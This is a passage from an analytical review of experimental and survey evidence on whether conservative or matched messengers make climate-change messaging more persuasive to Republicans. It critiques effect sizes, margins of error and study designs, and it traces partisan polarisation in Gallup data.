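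| Republicans: it is human-caused | 19% | 29% | +10 points (±7) |
| Republicans: it will harm future generations | 25% | 41% | +16 points (±8) |
| Democrats: global warming is real | 87% | 93% | +6 points (±6) |
| Democrats: it is human-caused | 76% | 85% | +9 points (±8) |

For the first row, an even split gives 270 Republicans in each kind of area, and the margin is

1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 270 + 0.33 × 0.67 / 270) ≈ 0.08.

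The seven-point difference could therefore be due to chance, while the sixteen-point difference almost certainly isn't.

These margins are too narrow because the researchers assigned zip codes rather than individuals. Neighbours tend to have similar views, so ten Republicans from one zip code provide less information than ten from different places. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of respondents per zip code and ρ measures how similar neighbours' answers are. With ten Republicans per zip code and a ρ of 0.05, for example, the margin on the first result would grow from 8 points to about 10. The result for future generations would still be clear, and the interval for human causes would only just exclude zero.

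The published gains match the simple differences in the table. The Christian Science Monitor reports gains of 7 points in belief that warming is happening, 10 in belief that humans are causing it, and 11 in how important people consider the issue. The researchers also made the two groups broadly similar in age, sex and political leanings, and used the first survey to check for other changes in opinion. That check is useful but imprecise. If the first survey had about as many Republicans as the second, subtracting any earlier gap between the areas would widen the margin of error on the 7-point gain to about 11 points, even before allowing for zip codes.

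Grist, an environmental magazine, reports that worry about global warming rose by 13 points among Republicans exposed to the videos. That increase may matter more than the other gains, since worry is one of the better predictors of support for climate policy. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that changing people's basic beliefs about the climate doesn't always change their behaviour or the policies they support.

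The results for Democrats make the study harder to interpret. Democrats in treated areas were 6 points more likely to think warming was real and 9 points more likely to think humans were causing it, so the matching effect on each question was only one point, plus or minus about 10. The matching effect may have been larger for concern for future generations, since The Journalist's Resource mentions gains among Democrats only on the other two questions.

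It is also odd that Democrats' views changed at all, because the campaign aimed its advertisements at conservatives. If the targeting was loose and many Democrats saw the videos, then on two of the three questions the speakers persuaded Democrats about as well as they persuaded Republicans, the group they were chosen to reach. If few Democrats saw them, some other difference between the treated and untreated areas probably explains the change, and it could also have inflated the gains among Republicans. Neither possibility supports the idea that the videos worked because Republicans identified with the speakers.

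The researchers also had an interest in the outcome, because they had helped develop the videos they tested. The Scimex press release *Clue Republicans in on climate change with the carrot, not stick* lists Fenton Communications, a public relations firm, among the study's funders, and Partnership for Responsible Growth names the same firm as a partner in the campaign.

### A second analysis of the same data

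*Machine learning reveals how personalized climate communication can both succeed and backfire* (Harinen, Filipowicz and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed the second survey and reproduced the seven-point gain among Republicans. It then looked for differences by age, ethnicity and other characteristics across all parties. This table, from its regression on ethnicity, shows the share of respondents who thought global warming was happening.

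| Respondents | Untreated areas | Treated areas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 64% | 63% | −1 point |
| Hispanic | 73% | 81% | +8 points |
| Black | 58% | 80% | +22 points |
| Other | 49% | 76% | +26 points |

White respondents, who made up about three-quarters of the sample, showed no measurable change, with a margin of error of about five points either way. If the videos persuaded white Republicans, either the gain was too small to show in the average or other white respondents moved in the opposite direction.

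The gains among Black respondents and those in the "other" category are surprisingly large for a few online videos aimed at conservatives. Judging from the standard errors, each of these groups had only about 80 people in the treated areas and 80 in the untreated ones. Some of the gain is probably due to respondents in the untreated areas being unusually sceptical. The standard errors also don't account for assignment by zip code.

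Harinen and colleagues also claim that the campaign backfired among white, middle-aged people. They trained a model to predict how people would respond to the campaign. They found that living in a treated area made people 45 points less likely to believe in warming among the tenth with the worst predicted response, and 64 points more likely among the tenth with the best.

Those figures are probably far too large because of how the researchers tested the model. They created each new dataset by drawing 1,600 respondents at random from the original 1,600, with repeats allowed, and then split it into a training set and a test set. The same person could therefore appear in both. On average, about 55% of each test set would be people who were also in the training set, which makes the model's predictions look more accurate than they are.

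The simpler regressions give little sign of a backfire. Among people aged 55 to 64, belief in warming was 8 points lower in the treated areas, but the margin of error was about 10 points. A campaign that followed the paper's advice to target younger, non-white people might, on weak evidence, give up on the older white conservatives it most wanted to reach.

### What the speakers contributed

The study compared areas that received a month of advertisements with areas that received none, so it measured the combined effect of the speakers, their arguments and about seven reminders of climate change. No area received the same arguments from unmatched speakers or without an identified speaker. Each speaker also made a different argument, so even separate results for each video could not have distinguished the effect of the messenger from that of the argument.

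The study also can't distinguish between explanations for a messenger effect. Inglis and Taylor were Republicans, which might have earned them trust, but both had changed their minds about climate change, which might have surprised viewers of either party. Surprise could explain the gains among Democrats, but so could the facts themselves.

Separating these effects would take a much larger survey. Suppose the speakers' identities accounted for half of the seven-point gain. To have an 80% chance of detecting that 3.5-point difference, researchers would need about 3,000 Republicans sent the matched videos and another 3,000 sent unmatched ones, even before allowing for zip codes. Goldberg and colleagues had about 270 in each group.

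A speaker who didn't share the audience's identity might still have helped. In *Reaching Across the Aisle*, Page and Ruebeck (2025) passed on real invitations from Democrats to email Congress about climate change. The recipients were Democrats and Republicans who believed that humans were the main cause of climate change. Seeing an invitation raised the share who sent an email by 5.8 percentage points among Democrats and 2.1 points among Republicans.

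Democrats were more likely to send an email to begin with (25%, compared with 8% of Republicans), so the two gains were almost the same proportionally, at 23% and 25%. The gain among Republicans has a margin of error of about two points, so it may be close to zero, but there is no sign that the invitations backfired. Democrats predicted that hiding their party would make their invitations to Republicans more than three times as effective. Page and Ruebeck didn't test invitations from Republicans, so we don't know how much better a fellow Republican would have done.

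### How a real campaign differs from a survey experiment

In a survey experiment, researchers show participants the message and usually question them straight afterwards. Goldberg told Good Morning America, in *Tailoring climate change messaging for conservatives could shift understanding of crisis*, that people scrolling past advertisements give them only shallow attention, which makes lasting persuasion difficult. They also see other posts that may contradict the message. He was encouraged that the videos seemed to work anyway.

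Figures from other campaigns show that people give little attention to online advertisements. Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (*Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, 2023) ran a 27-second vaccine advertisement on YouTube. In the average county, 41% of viewers watched at least ten seconds and 12% watched all of it.

Repetition can make up for some of this. If people have a 12% chance of watching each of seven showings to the end, about 59% will watch at least one in full. If only those viewers changed their minds, a seven-point gain across everyone would require a gain of about 12 points among them. That is four times the gain from the best message in the megastudy of climate messages, where participants were paying attention. Such a gain is possible, since people may have seen several videos, but it is another reason to suspect that the true effect was smaller.

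Research on election advertising also suggests smaller effects. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people in 59 experiments. On average, an advertisement changed a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points.

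Matching helped among Democrats but not Republicans. Democrats moved by 0.11 points in the intended direction after an advertisement that favoured their side and by −0.03 after one that favoured Republicans. Republicans moved by about 0.04 points whichever side the advertisement favoured. The advertisements differed in content as well as sponsor, so even the result for Democrats can't be attributed to the messenger alone.

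These experiments measured the effect of one extra advertisement in an election already full of them. Coppock and colleagues had no data on whether the effects of repeated advertisements add up. If they do, seven advertisements at 0.7 points each would produce a gain of about five points, which is not far from the New Climate Voices result. People may also be more willing to change their minds about climate science than about a presidential candidate. In a field experiment on a real campaign, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) found that digital advertisements shown more than 1.1 million times had only a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote.

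Goldberg and colleagues also did not measure how long the gains lasted, which matters because the effects of political advertisements usually fade quickly. In *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions*, Wertz, Babińska and colleagues (2026) report more durable results from silent Instagram videos, 10 to 15 seconds long, that presented facts mainly as text. Across 28 tests on climate change, the odds of giving the answer the video supported were on average 2.46 times as high among people who had watched it as in the control group. Two of the three videos they followed up still showed a difference after 229 days.

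These results are too unreliable to show that a campaign could do without well-known speakers. The treated group included only people who had watched at least half of a video, while the control group had no such filter. People who choose to watch a climate video probably already accept climate science more readily, and that difference would still be there 229 days later. Instagram's delivery system also gave the two groups different mixes of age and gender. Wertz and colleagues say they can't make strong causal claims.

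### Campaigns that compared speakers

Two later public health campaigns did vary the speaker. *Experimental evidence on improving COVID-19 vaccine outreach among migrant communities* (Tjaden, Haarmann and Savaskan, 2022) describes a Facebook campaign that advertised vaccination appointments to Arabic, Russian and Turkish speakers in Germany and reached almost 890,000 people. The researchers randomly varied whether the ads showed a government official, a religious leader, a doctor or a family.

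The researchers had expected migrants to distrust officials, but Arabic and Russian speakers clicked most often when the advertisement showed one. Among Arabic speakers, the odds of clicking were half as high with a religious leader as with an official. Among Turkish speakers, they were 1.5 times as high with the religious leader. A campaign that picked its messenger on that common assumption about migrants would have chosen badly for two of the three groups.

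The second campaign's subject is closer to climate change. Aminpour, Helgeson and Ferraro (2022), in *The choice of message and messenger to drive behavior change*, showed advertisements about the dangers of wildfire smoke to 1.8 million Facebook users in the western United States. They varied the source and the framing separately. Telling the story of someone who had suffered from smoke, rather than listing facts, raised the click rate by 25%. Attributing the advertisement to an academic source rather than a government one raised it by 2%, which was not statistically significant.

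The source cue was weak, however, because the only difference was whether the page's name ended in ".edu" or ".gov". A familiar face might have had a larger effect. Both studies measured clicks, which show interest in an advertisement but not a change in belief. Neither study tested speakers from different political parties.

Larsen and colleagues' vaccine advertisement did use a party leader, showing Donald Trump recommending the COVID-19 vaccine in interviews on Fox News. It reached 6 million people in October 2021. The researchers randomly chose which counties with lagging vaccination would get the advertisement, and estimate that it led to 103 extra vaccinations in the average treated county, or about 104,000 in all, at roughly a dollar each.

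That would be very cheap, but the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range from 52 fewer vaccinations per county to 257 more. The effect was also larger in counties where Trump had less support, which is the opposite of what a simple matching theory predicts, although the most pro-Trump counties may have had more people who had firmly decided against the vaccine. The study didn't test any other speaker, so it can't show whether Trump did better than a doctor would have.

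*Endorsements vs. information* reports less encouraging results from survey experiments. Partisan endorsers often made people less willing to be vaccinated, and Trump's endorsement polarised respondents, while nonpartisan information often helped. A real campaign can avoid some of this backlash by choosing who sees each advertisement. YouTube showed Trump's advertisement most often on the Fox News channel, where few Democrats would have seen it. A divisive speaker may therefore be more useful in a targeted campaign than a survey of the whole public suggests, provided the targeting works.

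## Experiments that vary the messenger and the values separately

In the New Climate Voices advertisements, Bob Inglis said that climate action could create jobs without bigger government. Republicans who found this persuasive may have been responding to a fellow Republican, or to an argument that fit their values regardless of who made it. These effects are hard to separate in most campaigns with matched speakers, because conservatives who talk about climate change usually make conservative arguments.

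Researchers can separate the effects of the messenger and the values by writing one message that appeals to conservative values and another that appeals to liberal ones, then attributing each message to both kinds of speaker. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland similarly varied both the speaker and whether the message used a security frame. The invented figures below show the share of conservative readers who support a climate policy after reading each version.

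| Argument | Conservative speaker | Liberal speaker | Messenger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 50% | 38% | +12 points |
| Liberal | 34% | 30% | +4 points |

The average messenger effect is (12 + 4) / 2 = 8 points. The conservative argument adds 16 points with the conservative speaker and 8 with the liberal one, an average of 12. A study that compared only a conservative making a conservative argument with a liberal making a liberal one would find a gap of 50 − 30 = 20 points. That gap is always the sum of the two averages, here 8 + 12, so it can't show how much the messenger or the argument contributed.

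The full design also shows whether the effect of the speaker's identity depends on the argument. Here that effect is eight points larger when the argument is conservative. A campaign with these results would gain little by having a conservative make a liberal argument.

### Conservative values from a conservative organisation

Hurst and Stern (2020) used this design in *Messaging for environmental action*. They drew on moral foundations theory, which holds that liberals judge right and wrong mainly by harm and fairness, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and purity. They wrote two appeals to move away from fossil fuels. According to ScienceBlog, they chose this subject because it had the least support of five environmental statements in a pilot study with students.

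The conservative appeal promised to "cut ties with terrorist nations" and restore America as a proud and independent economic leader. The liberal appeal called the change a "compassionate and equitable choice". In a blog summary of the paper, Xie reports that 640 liberals and conservatives each read one of the two appeals, which was attributed to a conservative, liberal or nonpartisan organisation. They then rated their support for the change and their interest in learning more or taking action. Across all their surveys, Hurst and Stern recruited 924 people.

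The best-known result comes from Ohio State University's *How to talk about the environment with people of either political leaning* (2020). Among conservatives, 49% of those who read the conservative appeal from a conservative organisation said they were now more likely to support moving away from fossil fuels, compared with 29% of those who read the liberal appeal from a liberal organisation. Both the appeal and the organisation differed between these groups, so the 20-point gap is not an estimate of what a conservative messenger adds.

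Xie reports that the liberal appeal failed with conservatives even when it came from a conservative organisation, so a matched messenger was not enough to make up for a message that ignored the audience's values. It is less clear whether the conservative appeal needed a conservative messenger, because two accounts from Ohio State University differ. According to one, the appeal worked only with a conservative source. According to the other, it worked better than the liberal appeal in general, and especially well with a conservative source. The appeal could be useful to a campaign without a conservative spokesman only if the second account is right.

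The surveys were too small to settle this. On an evenly divided yes-or-no question, researchers would need almost 800 conservatives to have an 80% chance of detecting that a conservative speaker added 20 points to one appeal and nothing to the other. Hurst and Stern had 924 participants, but many were liberals, and the participants were also split among three kinds of source. An even split of the 640 would mean that about 53 conservatives read each version, which would give even the 20-point gap a margin of error of 18 points.

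The question was also weak because it asked people whether the message had changed their minds. A conservative who liked seeing a conservative group praise American innovation might say yes without having changed his view of fossil fuels.

Liberals did not react against the conservative appeal, even when it came from a conservative organisation. This result is good news for a campaign that can't control who sees its message. It also fits the threat explanation, but liberals were already so supportive that they had little room to become more so, which could hide a preference for either source.

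### An attempt to repeat the result

In a master's thesis, *Reframing Environmental Messages and the Role of Identity in Wider Appeal*, Chen (2026) tested the idea again with 406 registered Democrats and Republicans. Participants read a liberal or conservative message from a liberal or conservative source. They responded similarly to the two messages, and their own party was the strongest predictor of their response. Chen found no evidence that the original result replicates, and cites an earlier replication by Kim and colleagues (2022) in which moral reframing had no effect on environmental intentions.

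These failures should lower confidence in the 49% figure, but Chen's study could easily have missed a real effect. Its two parties and four versions make eight groups of about 51 people each. At that size, a real gap between 49% and 29% would be statistically significant only a little over half the time.

### Republicans who resisted every version

An experiment in early 2014 with 476 Republicans and Republican-leaning independents had a less hopeful result. *Boomerangs versus Javelins* (Zhou, 2016), a journal article with an accompanying blog post, describes the experiment, and *Full of Hot Air?* (Zhou, 2016), a doctoral dissertation, gives the full results. Advocates sometimes cite the article and the dissertation separately, but both report the same experiment.

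Eight groups of participants read a paragraph in which a fictional former congressman, either a Republican or a Democrat, used one of four arguments to call for government action on climate change. Two of the arguments drew on issues that voters associate with Republicans: free markets and national security. The other two drew on justice for future generations and preparation for natural disasters, issues that a pretest had confirmed people associate with Democrats. A ninth group read only a neutral sentence about climate change as a political issue.

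Zhou took the quotations from real public figures. The free-market argument used Inglis's own words, and the security argument used an admiral's. The dissertation is therefore an unusual test of whether a real Republican's case for climate action sounds better to Republicans when a Republican makes it.

It did not. The table shows how each version changed support, on a scale from 0 to 18, for regulation, taxes and other government action, compared with the neutral sentence. The final column and the averages were calculated from the published results.

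| Argument | Republican speaker | Democratic speaker | Messenger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free markets | −1.78 | −0.79 | −0.99 |
| National security | −2.46 | −2.33 | −0.13 |
| Justice for future generations | −0.22 | −2.38 | +2.16 |
| Natural disasters | −0.49 | −0.50 | +0.01 |
| Average | −1.24 | −1.50 | +0.26 |

On average, the Republican speaker did better than the Democrat by 0.26 points, with a margin of error of about one point. The Republican had a sizeable advantage, of 1.9 points, only with the justice argument. With four comparisons, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one would look significant even if the speaker never mattered. Zhou reports no systematic effect of the speaker.

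Matching the values didn't help either. The two Republican arguments did 0.94 points worse than the two Democratic ones, again with a margin of about one point. The security argument produced the largest losses, even though some campaigners regard it as the natural way to reach conservatives.

Zhou concludes that the messages backfired because Republicans reason defensively when a message threatens their political identity. All eight versions lowered support, and he writes in his blog post that persuasion made Republicans more resistant regardless of content or source. The eight results are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because all the comparisons use the same group of about 50 people who read the neutral sentence. If those people happened to be unusually supportive of climate policy, every message would appear to backfire. The average loss across all the messages was 1.34 points,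 which was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.073).

The loss was larger, at 3.22 points, among the 37% of participants who were very interested in politics, and close to zero among the rest. Zhou expected this because people who follow politics closely are better at recognising a message that contradicts their party and at arguing against it. But the neutral group probably contained only about 20 such people, and later researchers have rarely found backfire effects, so it is safer to conclude that the messages failed to persuade.

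The comparison between speakers is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the neutral group. But Zhou had no version without a speaker, and he left out Democrats, partly for lack of money, so the effect of matching can't be calculated. The experiment was also a poor test of Benegal and Scruggs's idea that personal risk makes Republican politicians persuasive, because a fictional former congressman has no seat to lose.

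### When a label does not create a shared identity

Republicans may not see a Republican who demands new climate taxes as one of their own. In *Promoting Climate Change Abatement Policies in the Face of Motivated Reasoning*, Carpenter and Cruz (2021) studied whether readers felt "oneness" with a source, a sense that they and the source belonged together. The liberal source worked as expected, but the conservative source failed to create that feeling among Republicans. In their later paper, Carpenter and Cruz suggest that the description of the conservative source, which stressed conservative economic leadership, was too weak.

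Zhou did not report whether readers felt they had anything in common with the congressman. An experiment like his can therefore show that a party label adds little, but not that a shared identity would add little if people felt it. The difference matters to campaigners, who can choose a speaker whose record and manner conservatives recognise. It also makes the theory harder to disprove, because its supporters can explain any failure by saying the speaker wasn't conservative enough. Researchers should measure directly whether people feel a shared identity, before they know whether the message worked.

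When a matched speaker persuades people, the match may not be the reason. Cruz and Carpenter (2024), in *The Roles of Identity- and Belief-Driven Motivated Reasoning and Source Credibility*, discuss the possibility that apparent partisan effects are by-products of how credible people find each source. In that case, a campaign could look for speakers whom conservatives find credible, whatever the speakers' politics.

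### Jobs, governors and interest groups

Two other experiments varied the speaker and the argument separately. In *Framing and Source Credibility in American Political Discourse About Climate Change*, Calderwood (2021) showed 601 people a message about national security or public health from a Republican or Democratic governor. Calderwood generally found no interaction between the version people read and their own party, so the dissertation offers little support for matching.

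Diamond and Zhou (2022), in *Whose policy is it anyway?*, had more encouraging results. In an experiment with 2,145 people, they presented clean energy policies as a way either to address climate change or to create jobs, and attributed the message to business, environmental or labour groups. The jobs argument was most effective when it came from business or environmental groups. Messages that raised support in one party did not reduce it in the other, and often raised it there too.

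Environmental groups are a poor match for conservatives, so a jobs argument may work without a matched messenger. The lack of backfire also makes it less likely that Zhou's earlier result holds for Republicans in general. But the two experiments involved different policies, and many people who would reject a new tax on industry might support a clean energy project.

### Forty-one scientists on video

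In *More than scientists*, Hine, Phillips and colleagues (2025) showed each of 581 American adults six short videos, drawn at random from a set of 41, in which climate scientists explained why climate change mattered to them personally. After each video, viewers rated how motivated they felt to act and to find out more, on a scale from 1 to 5.

Viewers felt more motivated when the scientist was attractive, older, filmed in nature or male. A one-point difference in attractiveness, on a five-point scale, went with a 0.30-point difference in motivation. The difference was 0.14 points for 20 extra years of age, 0.10 for a natural setting and 0.05 for being male. Appearing with family members made no significant difference.

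The researchers also used software to count kinds of words in each script. Formal, confident, personal or upbeat language had no significant effect. Talk of risk slightly reduced motivation, while longer messages and ones about the future slightly increased it.

Hine and colleagues stress that the speakers' attributes explained 21% of the variation in each viewer's ratings, whereas each of their two main sets of language measures explained less than 1%. But 72% of the total variation was between viewers, some of whom were more motivated than others whatever they watched. The speakers' attributes therefore explained about 6% of the total variation (0.21 × 0.28).

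Part of that 6% may not be an effect of the speaker. The viewers themselves rated how attractive each scientist was, on a list that included "charming" and "likeable", so people who enjoyed a video probably gave it high marks on everything. The other attributes came from only a few speakers. Only 12 videos had natural settings, for example, and each had its own script. The analysis treats thousands of ratings as if they were evidence about natural settings in general, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

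None of the speaker effects depended significantly on the viewer's politics, but two of the language effects did. As the researchers had predicted, words about community motivated left-leaning viewers more, and words about achievement motivated right-leaning viewers more. Three similar predictions, about power, reward and risk, failed. The two effects that matched the predictions were also very small. A typical difference in achievement language changed the gap between a fairly conservative and a fairly liberal viewer by less than 0.1 points.

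All the speakers were scientists, and the researchers didn't vary or report their politics, so the study can't show whether a conservative scientist would do better with conservatives. It does suggest that a campaign shouldn't choose a speaker on politics alone, since an appealing scientist might be more effective than a dull conservative.

### A rough combined estimate

No published meta-analysis appears to measure how much a messenger's identity adds to a climate message. Neither Rode, Dent and colleagues' meta-analysis nor the megastudy of widely cited climate messages isolates the effect of the messenger.

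Two of the experiments, one by Zhou and one by Bolsen and colleagues, are similar enough to combine in a rough average. Both gave Republicans the same appeals from either Republican or Democratic politicians and asked about climate policy. The Republican speaker's advantage was 0.05 standard deviations (±0.19) in Zhou's experiment and about 0.1 (±0.26) in the other. The average, weighted by precision, is 0.07 (±0.15). For a policy that half of Republicans support, that is about 3 percentage points (±8).

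A campaign could reasonably expect little or no gain from choosing a Republican politician over a Democratic one. It is unlikely to gain as much as the 19 points that Van Boven and colleagues found with a much stronger party cue.

The table sets out the main experiments in this section. Messenger effects are for conservatives or Republicans unless it states otherwise.

| Study | Sample | What it varied | Messenger effect | Matching effect |
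|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurst and Stern | 924 liberals and conservatives in all | Liberal or conservative values; liberal, conservative or nonpartisan organisation | Positive with conservative values, none clear with liberal values | Probably positive, but no separate estimate |
| Chen | 406 Democrats and Republicans | Liberal or conservative values and source | Did not replicate Hurst and Stern | Did not replicate Hurst and Stern |
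| Zhou | 476 Republicans and leaners | Four arguments; Republican or Democratic former congressman | +0.26 (±1.0) on a scale from 0 to 18 | Not measurable without Democrats |
| Diamond and Zhou | 2,145 people | Climate or jobs; business, environmental or labour group | Depended on the argument, across the whole sample | No backfire in the other party |
| Hine and colleagues | 581 adults | 41 videos of different scientists | Small advantages for older, male and attractive speakers, across all viewers | Speakers' politics not varied |

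## Party leaders' statements and thirty years of climate opinion

Each participant in the experiments so far saw at most a few messages, from speakers the researchers had chosen. Outside an experiment, a matched speaker has to compete with all the presidents, members of Congress, broadcasters and campaigners that Republicans hear talk about climate change for years.

The two parties' leaders have sometimes agreed about the environment. Guber (2017) recalls in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* that the House of Representatives passed amendments to the Clean Air Act by 401 votes to 25 in 1990. James Inhofe co-sponsored the bill, and Mitch McConnell voted for it in the Senate. Benegal and Scruggs used Inhofe's later denial of man-made warming in their main experiment and McConnell's in their pilot.

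During the 1990s, conservatives fought the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty limiting greenhouse gas emissions, by attacking climate science as well as the treaty's cost. By 2013, the average Democrat and the average Republican in Congress were more than 70 points apart on the League of Conservation Voters' 100-point scale of environmental votes.

### How voters moved apart

Gallup has asked Americans about global warming since 1997. This table shows the share of each party who thought its effects had already begun, and the share who thought human activity was the main cause. The figures up to 2016 come from *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016), and those for 2026 come from Gallup and NCSE's *Concerns about climate change remain high but politicized, says Gallup*.

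| Year | Effects have begun: Republicans | Effects have begun: Democrats | Human cause: Republicans | Human cause: Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 48% | 52% | not asked | not asked |
| 2001 | 49% | 61% | 53% | 70% |
| 2008 | 42% | 76% | 40% | 72% |
| 2010 | 29% | 70% | 31% | 68% |
| 2016 | 41% | 75% | 43% | 84% |
| 2026 | 28% | 82% | 28% | 90% |

The gap between the parties on the first question grew from 4 points to 54. The Republican share fell by 20 points and the Democratic share rose by 30, so growing Republican scepticism accounts for less than half of the divergence. On human causes, the Republican share fell by 25 points and the Democratic share rose by 20.

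Republicans did not become steadily more sceptical either. Their sharpest fall, of 13 points, came between 2008 and 2010, and they had recovered most of it by 2016. Each poll covered just over 1,000 adults. If about 300 of them were Republicans, the margin of error on a change between two polls is about eight points, so the 13-point fall was real, but many smaller changes may not have been.

Some of the change may also come from people switching parties. Suppose 48 of every 100 Republicans think the effects of warming have begun, as in 1997. If 28 of those 48 leave the party and nobody changes their mind, 20 of the remaining 72, or 28%, still think so, which matches the 2026 figure. The real departures can't have been that one-sided, but polls that survey different people each year can't show how much of the decline came from Republicans changing their minds and how much from believers leaving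 the party.

### Democratic leaders and a Republican backlash

Prominent Democrats may have driven Republicans away from climate science by supporting it. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, make the most detailed case for this. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a quarterly measure of climate scepticism from 2001 to 2014 and an annual one from 1986 to 2014. They used software to code news coverage and track possible causes of scepticism over the same periods, including statements by politicians of each party.

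Climate scepticism, including among Republican voters, changed with party leaders' statements in the news, and the link was strongest for statements by Democrats. Merkley and Stecula conclude that Republicans were reacting against Democrats. On this account, a Republican who repeatedly hears Democrats call for climate action comes to see climate change as a Democratic issue and becomes more doubtful about the science.

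A correlation of this kind could also run the other way, with politicians responding to public opinion, so Merkley and Stecula tested which came first. A simple version of such a test uses this equation:

scepticism this quarter = a + b × scepticism last quarter + c × Democratic statements last quarter + error

Here a is a constant, b measures how strongly scepticism persists from one quarter to the next, and c measures how much the Democrats' statements add to the prediction. If c is reliably above zero, the statements help predict scepticism after allowing for its earlier level. Researchers then swap the two variables to test whether scepticism also predicts the statements.

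A rise in scepticism after Democratic leaders talk about climate change may have another cause. They talk about it most when they have a bill to pass, and a bill also prompts Republican leaders to attack it and companies to campaign against it. If the Democrats speak first and the opposition replies a few weeks later, the Democrats' statements will predict the rise in scepticism even if the opposition caused all of it. Researchers can control for the opposition's statements, but only if they can measure them well.

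The series are also short, at either 56 quarters or 29 years. Two series that drift upwards will be correlated even if they are unrelated, as smartphone ownership and Republican scepticism were after 2001. Analysts can remove the trends, but that leaves only smaller movements to explain. Merkley and Stecula had nearly 200 polls to measure those movements, an average of fewer than four per quarter.

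They also ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, and take its results as further evidence that the cues cause scepticism. Random assignment solves the problem of whether the cues or the scepticism came first. But an experiment can only show that a Democrat's statement can make Republicans more sceptical, not how much of the change since the 1990s came from such statements.

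Other experiments, including Benegal and Scruggs's pilot and Page and Ruebeck's test of invitations to email Congress, have found little sign of a backlash against a single Democratic message. These results don't refute Merkley and Stecula, because years of repetition could teach people to associate an issue with one party even if a single message does not. But a campaign has little reason to fear that one Democratic spokesman will do great harm.

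The Gallup figures offer a rough check. The best-known Democratic messenger on climate change was Al Gore, the former vice president. His film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006 and won an Academy Award in 2007, the year he shared the Nobel Peace Prize. Between March 2006 and March 2008, the share of Republicans who thought the effects of warming had begun fell from 45% to 42%, and the share who blamed human activity fell from 44% to 40%. Both changes are within the margin of error.

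The large fall came in the next two years, after Barack Obama became president and Democrats tried to pass a national limit on emissions. That fits the backlash account if a president's support is a much stronger signal than a film. However, acceptance among Democrats also fell over those two years, by six points on the first question and four on the second, so something that affected everyone, such as the recession, may have contributed.

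If Merkley and Stecula are right, Democratic leaders could have reduced Republican scepticism by saying less. But they might then have lost support on their own side, where acceptance was rising. Egan and Mullin (2023), in *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change*, note that more than one in six House Democrats voted against the emissions bill in 2009, and that it failed in the Senate in 2010. In 2022 a more united Democratic Party passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which they call the most consequential federal climate law up to that point, with no Republican votes.

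Polarisation may have helped to produce that unity. But a policy backed by only one party is easier for the other to reverse, as President Trump showed when he overturned many of Obama's climate rules. Campaigners who want a policy to outlast changes of government have more reason to worry about Republican opinion than those who want to pass a bill this year.

### What conservatives heard from their own side

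*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) also traces scepticism to political leaders, but its evidence is more consistent with Republican leaders influencing their own voters. Tesler compared climate change with evolution, another subject on which many conservatives doubt the scientific consensus. If religion or a general distrust of science explained conservatives' doubts about climate change, their doubts about evolution should have followed a similar pattern.

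Following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of climate scepticism among conservatives, but it made no difference to their views on evolution. This is what we would expect if conservatives learned their doubts from political debate, because politicians and the media argued constantly about climate change and much less about evolution.

Graphs that Tesler supplied for The Monkey Cage's *You Want More Epistemic Closure?* (2011) show an earlier version of the pattern. Better-educated liberals and conservatives disagreed more about global warming than less-educated ones did. Educated people tend to follow politics more closely, so they hear more of what their leaders think.

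People who follow the news differ from those who don't in many other ways, and strong conservatives may seek out political news because of views they already hold. Tesler partly addresses this problem by comparing opinion over time. In the 1990s, before the media treated climate change as a party issue, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about global warming. Attentive conservatives therefore can't have been hostile to climate science by nature, and what they were hearing probably changed.

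Tesler also compared countries, and the United States was the only one where interest in politics predicted both more scepticism among conservatives and more belief among liberals. If political interest simply made people's views more extreme, the same pattern should have appeared elsewhere.

None of these comparisons can separate the effects of Republican and Democratic leaders' statements, because conservatives who follow the news hear Republicans dismissing climate change and Democrats demanding action, often in the same story. Tesler's national survey experiment comes closer to separating them. Its results suggest that Americans would be less sceptical about man-made warming if more Republicans in Congress accepted it, but that a growing consensus in Congress on evolution would not reduce doubts about evolution.

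So Republican leaders can probably move opinion on climate change, which agrees with the large effects in the experiments on party endorsements. This is compatible with Merkley and Stecula's account, since voters can follow their own leaders and also react against the other party's. Tesler's account implies that campaigners need more Republicans to speak out, while Merkley and Stecula's implies that having fewer Democrats do so might help as much.

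### Industry, think tanks and the argument over blame

Dunlap and colleagues put more weight on organised opposition from what they call a "denial countermovement" of fossil fuel companies, business groups, conservative think tanks, conservative media and a small number of dissenting scientists. In 2009, groups such as Americans for Prosperity, which the conservative donors Charles and David Koch supported, turned the anger of the new Tea Party movement against the Democrats' climate bill. People who identified with the Tea Party were considerably more sceptical about climate change than other Republicans.

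A 2014 review, *The ideological divide and climate change opinion*, reports that the Koch brothers gave at least $48 million to groups that deny global warming. The spending shows that the campaign was serious but does not show that it changed what voters believed. The review also cites a comparison of newspapers in 2001 and 2007 in which American papers used twice as many words suggesting uncertainty about climate change as Spanish papers. This is a sign that doubt reached ordinary readers, though journalists in the two countries may write differently for other reasons.

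In an essay quoted on the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* page, Merkley and Stecula argue there is "relatively little evidence" that the misinformation campaign directly reached or influenced the public in a meaningful way. They point out that people who deny climate change appeared in no more than 25% of news articles on the subject between 1984 and 2014.

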